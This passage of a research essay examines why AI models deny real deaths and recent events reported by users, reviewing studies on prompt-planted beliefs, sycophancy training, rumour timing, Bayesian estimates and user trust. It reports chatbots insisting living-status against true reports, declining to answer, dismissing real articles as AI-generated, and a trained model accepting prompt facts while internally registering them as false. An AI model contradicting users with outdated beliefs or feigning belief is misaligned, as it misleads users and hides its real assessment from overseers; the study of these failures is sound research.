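| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 71.6% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7% | 93.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86.6% | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 92.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0% | 88.8% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 86.2% | 80.5% | 83.7% |

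With the basic prompt, the models' answers agreed with most of what they read about unfamiliar events, true or false. False passages misled them less often about events that might be in their training data. On questions about events before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer for only 42.7 per cent of the false passages, but the right answer for 92.3 per cent of the true ones.

These results count against the idea that models distrust all news from after their cutoffs. But *FutureBench* includes questions such as whom a president nominated for a post, and a model usually has no stored answer when the event is recent, whereas an obituary contradicts something the model already holds. The questions also assumed that the event had happened, and the instructions called for only a short answer or the fixed phrase, so a model had little opportunity to deny it.

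The instruction to check the passage did more harm than good on these recent events, because for every model it reduced the share of right answers from true passages by more than the share of planted answers from false ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of right answers fell by 15.6 percentage points and its share of planted answers by 10.7, mainly because it declined to answer more often. For o4-mini, the instruction even raised the share of planted answers, to 94.2 per cent. This is unsurprising, since a model needs a second source to establish whether an unfamiliar event happened and cannot do so by rereading one passage about it.

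Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that warned of deliberately misleading passages and told the model to trust its own knowledge in any conflict. On events from before the cutoff, all five models they tested gave the planted answers less often, and their accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. A company that tested only such events might reasonably adopt this prompt, but in the Varnholt case the prompt would instruct the model to reject the obituary.

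The same prompt, tried on o4-mini with 902 of the recent questions, reduced the rate of planted answers from 82.3 to 75.2 per cent and the rate of right answers from true passages by 2.5 points. The loss of right answers is small, perhaps because few of these questions concerned anything the model had stored. It might be much larger on questions about deaths.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers. No human checked its grades, but GPT-5.1 agreed with 92 per cent of them in a sample of 200.

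### Following a statement without believing it

A model can repeat what a passage claims without treating it as true. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe anything placed in a marked part of its system prompt. They wanted safety researchers to be able to stage situations for the model, for instance by convincing it that nobody was testing it.

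Sutradhar and Roger had a language model write about 10,000 false facts of four kinds. Some contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada. Others were subtle errors, altered versions of past events, or events dated after the training cutoff. Language models then wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated each fact as true. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to produce these documents when the matching fact appeared in the prompt, and tested it on facts it had not seen in training.

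The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions it was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The rate excludes replies that act on the fact but name the prompt, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the model rejected the fact. In a separate test, the model before this training acted on the fact in 30 per cent of its replies, and most of those named the prompt as the source.

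Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates the activity in its middle layers into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In the untrained model, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. In the trained model, a false fact from the prompt looked much like a true one by this measure.

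Events dated after the cutoff were the exception. The trained model believed them less readily than a copy trained directly on them did, and they were among the facts it gave up most easily when a user objected. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model kept attributing these events to the prompt because it knew nothing about them.

Attributing a true but unfamiliar claim to its source is good behaviour. An assistant that replies "according to the obituary you pasted, she died last week" would lower its belief rate, even though it accepts the news and names its source. The lens results are more worrying because they suggest that a model can go along with a statement while internally registering it as false. Gemini similarly planned, in its written reasoning, to answer as though search results were real. But the claims in this experiment were false, so the untrained model was right to flag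 them. Researchers could test whether unfamiliarity alone makes a claim register as false by using the lens on true reports of recent deaths.

In one example, the trained model defended its false fact by dismissing the true one as outdated. A model can evidently produce the explanation that would resolve the Varnholt case, that one of two conflicting facts is outdated, although this model applied it to the wrong fact.

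### What unfamiliar statements do to other beliefs

Unfamiliar claims can also make a model less likely to accept facts it previously accepted. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models on true statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They recorded which statements each model accepted, then asked again with 100 other statements placed before each question.

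In some runs the added statements came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. In others the researchers invented the names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They counted the true statements that the model had accepted before the additions but called false, or neither true nor false, after them.

| Subject | After familiar fiction | After invented statements |
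|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 17–27% | 51–53% |
| Meanings of words | 29–34% | 49–67% |

These are median rates across the models, for two sets of statements of each type. The difference was less clear for medicines.

After reading a hundred claims about made-up cities such as Norminsk, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the city locations it had accepted before, even though those claims did not contradict the location of a real city such as Surat. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models deny deaths simply because their stored facts are fixed. The format may explain some of the effect, though, because a list of nonsense could lead a model to choose "neither true nor false" more often.

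The experiment measured the loss of old beliefs, so it cannot show whether a model would believe a true report that was new to it. A report of a celebrity's death is also only partly unfamiliar, since the name is well known and only the event is new. Dies and colleagues did not test facts that change over time, but they suggest doing so as an extension.

### The cost of teaching models to resist users

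Models also accept false claims from users. Developers have good reason to train against this sycophancy, but the training may teach a model to contradict users who are right.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how four small open models respond to wrong suggestions and to correct evidence. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. They also tried the note with "I think" in front, as though it were the user's own claim.

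| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

On average, every model gave less weight to the note when it came from the user. On one set of questions, about common misconceptions, the note worked slightly better when it came from the user. In Karpathy's exchange, Gemini likewise rejected headlines from him and accepted them from its search tool.

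The researchers then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. Three of the four models became more resistant on all four sets of questions. In nine of these 12 combinations of model and question set, the model also became worse at using at least one of the two forms of good evidence, though some of the declines were small. In the clearest case, Llama 3.1 gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its own errors about 50 points less often. On questions about lesser-known people and things, however, it improved at both.

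Training on both goals at once reduced the conflict but did not remove it. Ma and colleagues partly explain this by an overlap in the models' neurons. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in giving in to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in responding to evidence, so training that weakens one response is likely to affect the other.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a similar drawback. The experiment used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer to each but admitted to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of these suggestions.

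*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) paired each example of a mistaken user with one of a user who was right, so that the model would not learn to disagree every time. This method is limited for news because whoever labels the examples has to know which user is right, and nobody can label a death that has not happened yet. If most of the surprising claims in the data are false, a model may learn to treat surprising claims as false.

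System prompts can have a similar effect. One tested in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tells the model to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate" and not to change its answer just because the user objects. This is sound advice for a dispute about arithmetic, but a model that checks a claim about a recent death against its stored knowledge alone will find nothing to support it, and the instruction then gives the model a reason to keep its original answer.

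The tendency to correct users may also have grown. Nature Asia summarises a study in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. When a user stated a belief in the first person, models released since May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge it if it was false than if it was true. Such a model might well answer "I believe Varnholt has died" by disputing the death instead of acknowledging the belief. The figure doesn't show whether training against sycophancy caused the difference.

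Research on false premises has a similar gap. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) asked models loaded political questions, each of which took some claim for granted. The researchers also collected replies to questions with true premises, but analysed only how the models handled false ones, so the analysis does not show whether models wrongly contradicted true premises.

The direct evidence of a trade-off between sycophancy and openness to correction therefore comes from small models and questions whose answers do not change. It is still a hypothesis that the same trade-off makes commercial assistants deny deaths. The companies have not published comparisons of how their models respond to reports of recent events before and after such training.

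### Four possible causes and how to separate them

The experiments and case reports suggest four possible causes of denial: a strong memory of the person as living, the implausibility of the event, training to correct users, and training to treat input as possibly manipulated. Each fits some of the recorded conversations better than others.

| Possible cause | A case it fits | A case it fits badly |
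|---|---|---|
| Strong memory | ChatGPT insisting on Francis, who was pope for twelve years | ChatGPT accepting Blum's plain correction about Kirk at once |
| Implausible event | The denials of Maduro's capture | The death of Francis, who was 88 |
| Training to correct users | ChatGPT offering to correct the Irish columnist "gently but clearly" | Gemini doubting results from its own search tool |
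| Training to suspect manipulation | Gemini calling Karpathy's articles AI-generated | ChatGPT's "That didn't happen", in reply to a bare question |

Each cause has some experimental support. Dey and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that the more firmly a model remembers a fact, the less receptive it is to a passage that contradicts it. On implausibility, *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports that a model judging videos by their content alone was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events. The training studies show that developers can make a model resist correction without changing what it knows about the subject. Manipulation has the least evidence, mostly Gemini's reasoning and the conjecture about prompt injection.

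The causes probably work together. Stored knowledge can contradict what the model is told, and training influences whether the model sticks to that knowledge, checks it or acknowledges that it may be out of date. This would fit the very different refusal rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 4B on recent events.

Ordinary tests cannot easily separate the first two causes, because the deaths of famous people also attract the most hoaxes and the most surprise. Researchers could avoid this problem by training 12 copies of one base model on documents about an invented singer. Half of the copies would be trained on 100 documents and half on 10,000. Within each half, the singer would be 34 years old at the cutoff for three copies and 91 for the other three. Researchers would then fine-tune each copy in those groups of three differently: one with ordinary conversations, one with added examples of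 resisting mistaken users, and one with added examples of detecting forged or planted text.

Each copy would then receive news of the singer's death as a remark from the user, as a pasted obituary and as a search result. The current date would appear in every conversation, so that a mistaken idea of the year could not easily account for the replies. The four causes predict different results:

- If strong memory causes denial, the copies trained on 10,000 documents should deny the death more often, whatever the singer's age.
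- If implausibility does, denials should be more common for the singer of 34.
- If training to correct users does, the copies with that training should reject the user's remark much more often than the search result.
- If training to suspect manipulation does, the copies with that training should reject the obituary and the search result most often, and call them fake.

Because every copy differs from the others in known ways, the results would also show how these differences combine. For example, training a model to correct users might produce denials only when the model has also been trained on thousands of documents about the singer.

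The researchers could also ask each copy for the basis of its judgement. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini for false claims about events after its cutoff, letting it choose between specific facts, general knowledge, resemblance to a known conspiracy theory and no reliable basis. Such answers are weaker evidence than the rates of denial, since a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) used a simpler method that also works on commercial models. It asked four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to label genuine articles as real or fake, then compared how often they called entertainment news and hard news fake. Comparing obituaries with other recent articles in the same way would show whether models are more suspicious of reports of deaths.

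The experiment with the invented singer would also need false claims as a control. In some conversations, the user should misstate her birthplace. A copy that can distinguish an error from a change would reject the false birthplace but accept that she had died.

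## How quickly doubt about a reported death settles, and what a model should infer

People do invent the deaths of celebrities, so the assistant's guess that its user had probably seen a hoax about Elsa Varnholt was not absurd in itself. But a hoax about a living person rarely lasts long, so how much doubt a report deserves depends heavily on how much time has passed.

### Who confirms a death, and how fast

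Whether somebody has died is a yes-or-no question, and relatives, a hospital, an employer or a government office can usually each confirm the answer independently. A death also has public consequences that are hard to fake, such as a funeral or the choice of a successor. If the report is false, the person can refute it by appearing in public.

With Pope Francis, all of this happened quickly. He died at 7:35 a.m. on 21 April 2025, and Cardinal Kevin Farrell announced the death at 9:45 (Watkins, *Pope Francis has died on Easter Monday aged 88*, 2025). The director of the Vatican's health department used a heart monitor to confirm that the pope's heart had stopped. He read out his signed declaration at a rite that began at 8 p.m. (Catholic News Service, *Pope died of stroke, heart failure, coma, Vatican says*, 2025). The Vatican published the death certificate just over 12 hours after the death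 (Catholic News Agency, *Vatican releases Pope Francis’ cause of death*, 2025). By 25 April more than 250,000 people had come to see the body. The funeral was on 26 April, and the cardinals elected a successor 17 days after the death.

There was little room for doubt after the first morning, and none by the time ChatGPT denied the death six months later. But few institutions announce a death as formally as the Vatican does, so doubt about other deaths may not settle as quickly.

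Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, measured how long rumours of many kinds stay unresolved. They collected Twitter conversations about nine news stories from 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings plane crash. Journalists on the team followed the stories as they happened and later classified 330 conversations about rumours. The rumour proved true in 159 conversations, proved false in 68 and remained unresolved in 103. Where they could, the journalists also marked the tweet that resolved the rumour.

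The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took more than 14. Most true rumours were confirmed within five hours. Confirming that something happened is easier than establishing that it did not, because one good witness or document is enough. Since true rumours tend to resolve sooner, a report that is still unconfirmed after ten hours is more likely to be false than it was at the start.

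These medians are probably too short for rumours in general. The journalists found a tweet that settled the question for only 129 of the 227 true and false cases, and some of the others may have taken weeks. However, few of the rumours were about whether a named person had died, which is easier to establish than most things. One exception was the rumour in March 2015 that Vladimir Putin was ill or dead, which spread after he had not appeared in public for ten days and ended when he spoke on the eleventh day.

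Wikipedia edits give another measure of speed. Keegan and Brubaker (2015), in *‘Is’ to ‘Was’*, studied 6,132 English Wikipedia articles about people who died in 2012 and found an obvious jump in editing on the day of death. The median article received 15 revisions in the following year, compared with one in the years before. They counted all edits and didn't time the one that recorded the death, so their figures don't show how many hours it took. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of gaps in Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata, reports that earlier research found editors begin to update the average person's article on the day of death.

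The delay can be much shorter for very famous people. WABE's *Fastest 'was' in the West* describes editors racing to change the tenses in Queen Elizabeth II's Wikipedia article immediately after the announcement of her death. Even in 2005, a new user added the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin's death to Wikipedia on the day she died, 9 April, according to The Longest Now's *Wikipedia Deathwatch* (2005).

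Wikipedia is much slower when the person had no article while alive. *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016) examined articles about incidents in which African Americans died. Editors took an average of 361 days to create articles about 11 deaths before 2014, and 51 days for 16 deaths after 2014. A model that searches for a little-known person may therefore find no record of a real death for months. However, the denials in the case reports concerned people who were already famous.

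### Hoaxes and deaths that stayed uncertain

A false report of Francis's death circulated two months before he died. On 23 February 2025, while he was in hospital with pneumonia in both lungs, someone posted on Facebook in Spanish that he had died at 88. The post included a picture of him in an oxygen mask, taken from an AI-generated video. O'Rourke (2025), in *No, Pope Francis wasn’t dead as of Feb. 23*, rated the claim false two days later. On 23 March Francis left hospital and blessed a crowd from a balcony.

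He died 57 days after the false post, still aged 88. The training text of a model with a March 2025 cutoff could therefore include fact checks that called reports of his death false, but no true report of it. Those fact checks were correct when written, and O'Rourke's headline includes the date to which it applies. If a model learns the verdict without the date, that can lead it to reject the real news. Something similar may have happened when Grok cited celebrity websites as evidence that Val Kilmer was alive.

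Other false reports begin in private. *Digital Death Humour* describes a December 2022 trend in which TikTok users told relatives at holiday gatherings that a beloved celebrity had just died, and filmed their reactions. The pranks often imitated the style of breaking news. Someone could just as easily try this on a chatbot.

A few real deaths have remained uncertain for months or years. Mullah Omar, the founder of the Taliban, died in April 2013, but the Taliban concealed his death until July 2015, when they confirmed it after the Afghan government had announced it. Israel tried to kill Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, in an air strike on 13 July 2024, and said on 1 August that it had succeeded. Hamas did not confirm his death until 30 January 2025.

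In both cases, an armed group controlled the evidence and had a reason to hide it. Neither man appeared regularly in public, so outsiders could infer little from another month without a sighting. A model should treat a report of such a death more cautiously than a report of an actor's death. It should explain who claims what, because a flat statement that Deif was alive in October 2024 would have been wrong.

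Conspiracy theories about a death can last much longer than uncertainty about it. Menichini reports in *A Pope's Death Fosters Conspiracy Theories... Again* that rumours circulated for years that Francis had died and been replaced by a double. They gained momentum during his stay in hospital. Such a story can survive because its believers treat every public appearance as the double's, much as Gemini treated each of Karpathy's articles as another forgery.

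After a real death, the theories that last tend to concern its cause. Menichini recalls the theories about John Paul I, who died in 1978 after 33 days as pope and whose medical report the Vatican refused to release. Theories about Charlie Kirk's killing have followed the same course. Putterman (2026), in *Charlie Kirk’s assassination, one year later*, describes early claims that the shooting was staged, but the later theories she lists involve an exploding microphone, Israeli intelligence and Kirk's own colleagues, and all of them assume that he is dead. Utah's medical examiner certified that he died of a gunshot wound to the neck. A model could reasonably accept without hesitation that the killing took place while being cautious about who was responsible.

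### Why true reports outlast false ones

Estimating how often death reports are false is easier when true and false reports are collected in the same way. Zubiaga (2018), in *Learning Class-specific Word Representations for Early Detection of Hoaxes in Social Media*, gathered tweets from 2012 to 2014 that contained "RIP" followed by the name of somebody listed in Wikidata. He kept cases in which at least 50 tweets in a day named the person. This left 4,007 reports: 2,301 of real deaths, 614 of fake ones, and 1,092 commemorations of people who had died earlier.

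Excluding commemorations, there were about 3.7 real deaths for every fake one, so someone who believed every viral report would have been right 79 per cent of the time. The share of true reports probably varied widely between public figures, because hoaxers favour people whose deaths would shock. The paper's example is Justin Bieber, who was 20 at the end of the period.

Zubiaga also trained software to tell true death reports from false ones using only the tweets. The best version scored 0.65 out of 1 with only the first tweet, and 0.77 after five hours. Sorting the same reports later was much easier, because by then Wikidata listed who had died. He compared the date of the tweets with the date of death in a January 2015 copy of Wikidata, checked the matches by hand, and describes the task as straightforward.

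People also become less interested in passing on a story once they know whether it is true, especially if it turns out to be false, according to a 2015 preprint of the rumour study. Real deaths do not disappear from conversation the way hoaxes do. West, Leskovec and Potts (2021), in *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, counted mentions of 2,362 public figures in English-language news and on Twitter in the year before and the year after their deaths. For the median figure, mentions peaked at about 95 times their pre-death level in the news and about 280 times on Twitter.

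The mentions then dropped steeply for about a month and levelled off. For the rest of the year, the median public figure appeared in the news about as often as before the death, with a small rise on the first anniversary. The curve West and colleagues fitted to the news data implies that about two thirds of a typical figure's mentions that year came after the first month.

They counted mentions of the person, not of the death. But someone writing about a singer six months after her funeral will usually treat her as dead, even in an article about her records. If the report of a singer's death was false, later writers will treat her as alive.

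Zubiaga's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If we assume that each of the 614 hoaxes in his collection circulated for three days, fewer than two would have been circulating on an average day. Real deaths accumulated at about 767 a year, so a model would have missed about 767 of them twelve months after its cutoff, when users might believe in two fake ones. Real deaths outnumber hoaxes by 3.7 to one among new reports, but by about 450 to one among the people whom a user might describe as dead at that point. If each hoax lasted a month, the second ratio would still be about 46 to one.

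This estimate counts people rather than conversations. A hoax at its height draws far more comment than a death from last year, so the ratio of real deaths to hoaxes in remarks to a chatbot would be lower, perhaps much lower. But the direction would be the same, because every month adds real deaths that the model has missed, while old hoaxes drop out of circulation about as fast as new ones appear.

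### The calculation for one person

A model that hears of a particular death has to combine two things: how likely the person was to die in the time since its cutoff, and how much more often users report a death when it is real. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do this. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

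*odds of death after the report = odds of death before the report × (chance of the report if he is dead ÷ chance of the report if he is alive)*

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the report counts as evidence.

According to the United States Social Security Administration's life tables, the chance of dying within a year is roughly 14 per cent for a man of 88, Francis's age when he died, and 0.2 per cent for a man of 31, Kirk's age. If the model's cutoff was twelve months ago and both men were alive then, these are the base rates before any report of a death.

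There are no published figures for how often users report true and false deaths to chatbots, so these two rates are assumptions. If a public figure has died, users mention it in 5 per cent of the conversations in which he comes up. If he is alive, users report him dead in one such conversation in 10,000, because of a hoax, a prank, a test or a mix-up with somebody else. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500.

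For the man of 88, the odds before the report are 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.16. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 81 to one, a probability of about 99 per cent. For the man of 31, the odds before the report are about 0.002, and multiplying by 500 gives one to one, or 50 per cent.

The second result depends heavily on the assumed rate of false reports:

| False reports if he is alive (assumed) | Man of 88, probability of death | Man of 31, probability of death |
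|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 1,000 | 89% | 9% |
| 1 conversation in 10,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 conversation in 100,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

Only the ratio of the two assumed rates matters, so halving the rate at which users mention real deaths would have the same effect as doubling the rate of false reports.

Under any of these assumptions, a model should believe the user about the older man's death, so caution about hoaxes does not justify its denials about Francis. The younger man's case is harder because sudden death at 31 is rare enough that a bare remark may leave real doubt. The life table also describes ordinary men, and a rich, healthy athlete runs less risk than the average, while a political activist who receives threats may run more.

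Further evidence can quickly remove that doubt. Suppose the user pastes in a convincing obituary, and that users can produce one 20 times as often when the death is real as when it is not. This ratio is another assumption, and is deliberately low because a prankster might also forge an article. The obituary raises the odds that the man of 31 has died from even to 20 to one, or about 95 per cent. Each confirmation from a source that the user doesn't control, such as a search result, should raise them further.

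The way a user mentions a death is also evidence of whether it happened. If a user mentions what happened to a band "after he died last spring", the report of the death has apparently gone months without being refuted. A prank or a fresh hoax would normally present the death as news. The calculation treats casual mentions and announcements alike, so it probably gives too low a probability that a casually mentioned death is real.

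### When the model does not know how much time has passed

The result also depends on the time since the cutoff, because a person is more likely to have died over a longer period. The following figures are based on a likelihood ratio of 500 and a constant annual risk of death.

| Time since the cutoff | Man of 88, probability of death | Man of 31, probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 59% | 2% |
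| 3 months | 95% | 20% |
| 12 months | 99% | 50% |
| 24 months | 99% | 67% |

A week after its cutoff, a model would be right to treat a report of the younger man's death as probably false. But nobody outside the company is likely to be using the model that soon, and people commonly keep using models for many months after release.

A model cannot tell from its stored knowledge which row applies, because that knowledge doesn't change while people use the model. If the conversation gives no date, the model has to reason from how people normally use models, and its best guess should be that many months have passed.

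The estimate does not require the exact number of months since the training data ended. If gaps of three, 12 and 24 months are equally likely, the model should average the chance of death across the three and then apply the likelihood ratio. For the man of 31, this gives a 52 per cent probability that he has died, almost the same as assuming a gap of 12 months.

The serious mistake is to assume that no time has passed since the cutoff. The odds that a man alive at the cutoff has since died are then zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Even an obituary, a death certificate and a thousand news articles could not change the conclusion. Models do not necessarily carry out this calculation, but one that behaved as if it had set the odds to zero would show the same kind of disbelief that Gemini showed about the date.

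A new report can still be false, even if a year has passed since the model's cutoff. When a user writes that a 31-year-old man died this morning, only his risk of dying this morning counts in favour of the claim, not his risk over the whole year, and a hoax that began this morning has not had time to be exposed. About one in five of the new viral reports in Zubiaga's collection were fake. The model therefore has good reason to look for confirmation. Because its information about the man is a year old, it still has no reason to announce that he is alive.

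### What each mistake costs

The obvious objection to accepting reports of a death is that confirming a false one can do harm. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that a bombing at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Zubiaga and colleagues recall that the rumour caused alarm in the American stock markets. They also found that Twitter users tended to support every unverified rumour. A chatbot that agreed with all of these rumours would seem to be another independent source confirming them.

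This is a good reason for caution, but how much caution depends on what the user wants. If wrongly accepting a report does harm *A* and wrongly denying it does harm *D*, accepting is better than denying when the probability of death is above *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*). The ratios below are again assumptions, chosen to show how the threshold moves.

| What the user does | Harm if the model wrongly accepts | Harm if the model wrongly denies | Assumed *A* to *D* | Probability needed to accept |
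|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the death in passing | It leaves in place a belief the user already had | It contradicts a user who is right, perhaps one in mourning, and interrupts the task | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Asks whether the person has died | The user comes away with a false belief | The user comes away with a false belief | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Asks for text to publish | A false report reaches many readers, and possibly the person's family | The user drops or corrupts a true story | 50 to 1 | 98% |

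In the Varnholt conversation, the user only wanted to know which album to hear next. If the death had been a hoax, offering condolences and naming an album would have done little harm, because she already believed the report. Wrongly telling her that the singer was alive did more harm and had no benefit. At 12 months, the 31-year-old man's 50 per cent would also be above the threshold for a passing mention.

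For a direct question, he is exactly at the threshold, so the assistant should search if it can. Its answer matters more when the user doesn't already have one. A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are usually about equally bad. For example, a user who asks whether to cancel a hotel booking for a concert could lose money through either mistake.

Publishing a report of a death requires a much higher probability that it is true, 98 per cent. Even with the pasted obituary, the probability that the younger man is dead reaches only 95 per cent. A bare remark puts the older man just above the threshold, but an editor would rightly want more evidence for either man. The serious harm that publishing a false report would do is a reason to check the claim rather than deny it. When ChatGPT told Petersen that his article was unfit to publish and that Kirk was alive, it replaced a claim he could have checked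 with a false one.

All three comparisons leave out the option that the model usually has, which is to admit that it cannot confirm the death because it may have happened after its training ended. This reply does a small amount of harm, since it can sound evasive and a grieving user may not want to read about training data. If that harm is one-twentieth of the harm of wrongly denying a real death, the reply is better than a denial whenever the probability of death exceeds 5 per cent. Even for the man of 31, the probability at 12 months is 9 per cent under the highest assumed rate of false reports.

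A model can make this admission and still give the help the user asked for. If the death comes up only in passing, the model may not need to raise the matter. For an article, it can write the draft, point out that the date of death needs checking, and ask for a source or search for one. The unnamed image tool could have drawn Sam Rivers with the dates Petersen gave and told him that it had not verified them.

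A policy of denying reported deaths can mislead people on the same scale as accepting hoaxes, and for longer. A model that accepts a hoax may repeat it to thousands of people in an afternoon. This is a real danger in the first hours of a rumour, and a model with a search tool should use it to check. But a hoax usually misleads the model's users for a few days at most, whereas people keep mentioning a real death for as long as the model is in use.

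## What such errors do to users' trust

No published study appears to have measured how users' trust changes when a language model denies a death or other event they know to be real. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about chatbot errors in general and experiments with other kinds of mistakes, so conclusions about these denials are inferences.

Researchers measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system, or by observing their reliance on it, meaning whether they act on its answers. The two measures can give different results. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people tried a new interface for a tool that answers questions about research papers. They reported trusting the model less than with the ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

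Losing trust is sometimes justified. After the Varnholt conversation, the user has good reason to stop asking that assistant who is alive, but she would be overreacting if she also stopped using it for something it does better than her alternatives, such as translating lyrics. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly distinguishes over-reliance, in which people accept wrong recommendations, from under-reliance, in which they disregard correct ones.

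### What people say an error would do

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) came closest to asking about denial. The researchers told 299 American chatbot users that a chatbot's own answer can conflict with what it finds online, then described how it should handle such conflicts. One principle was that a chatbot should revise its answer more when a source moves it toward the truth than when a source moves it away. Of these users, 88 per cent said they would trust a chatbot less if it did not do this, and 86 per cent said they would use it less.

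A chatbot that rejects a genuine obituary breaks this principle. But 74 per cent of respondents also said they would lose trust in a chatbot that gave up a correct answer when a source contradicted it, as it would if it believed a death hoax. Users therefore want a chatbot to tell true reports from false ones. The respondents were judging imagined failures, with examples such as the number of countries in Africa. They also read each principle first, which may have made breaking it seem worse.

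In a larger survey about errors in news, the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,000 people in the United Kingdom for the BBC in May 2025. The BBC published the results, *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), alongside the EBU's audit. Of those questioned, 84 per cent expected that getting a fact wrong would greatly affect how far they trusted an AI summary, and only 11 per cent said no type of mistake would affect their trust.

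Ipsos also showed everyone a real AI summary that contained an error, and told half that journalists had checked it and found errors. Once people knew about the errors, the share who instinctively disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points. Forty-five per cent said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news. The 11-point change is much smaller than the 84 per cent figure might suggest, although the questions were different. In workshops with 36 other people, some participants who said they would be more careful went back to skimming when a later summary looked accurate.

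People report losing less trust after a model makes false statements than they predict they would. In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent said that a model's false statements had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant one. Some of those who lost trust had not known that models invent things, and probably lost it when the survey showed them an example.

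An assistant's mistake can also harm the news outlet it cites. When Ipsos asked who was to blame for an error, 20 per cent chose the technology, 18 per cent the company behind it and 13 per cent the news provider. In the workshops, people tended to blame the AI tool for a wrong date, but blamed the named outlet more when the error changed the meaning of the story. So when ChatGPT cites a page from the Finnish broadcaster Yle but names Francis as pope, a reader could blame Yle, even though its page had the right answer.

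Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all" (EBU, 2025). The BBC's survey supports the narrower claim that errors can damage the outlets an assistant names, but it did not test whether people then stop trusting news in general.

### Experiments on seeing a system make mistakes

The best-known evidence that people abandon a system after seeing it make mistakes predates chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done, using information from their applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

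The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw how the model's predictions for 15 students compared with the real results, another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Their confidence in the model averaged 2.49 out of 5 if they had seen only its results, compared with 3.04 among participants who had seen no results. Seeing human mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in human forecasts. In two further studies, participants predicted how states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their average error was nearly twice the model's, but seeing the model's results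 still made them less willing to use it.

This loss of trust was excessive, because participants gave up a better forecaster for a worse one. In the first study, the model's predictions would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. But the model's mistakes were wrong estimates of uncertain outcomes, while a denied death is a false statement about a known fact. A user who sees such a denial and then turns to a newspaper for news of deaths is choosing a better source.

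In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested how confident mistakes affect users' trust. They simulated a system that answered 60 invented questions and gave a percentage confidence for each answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

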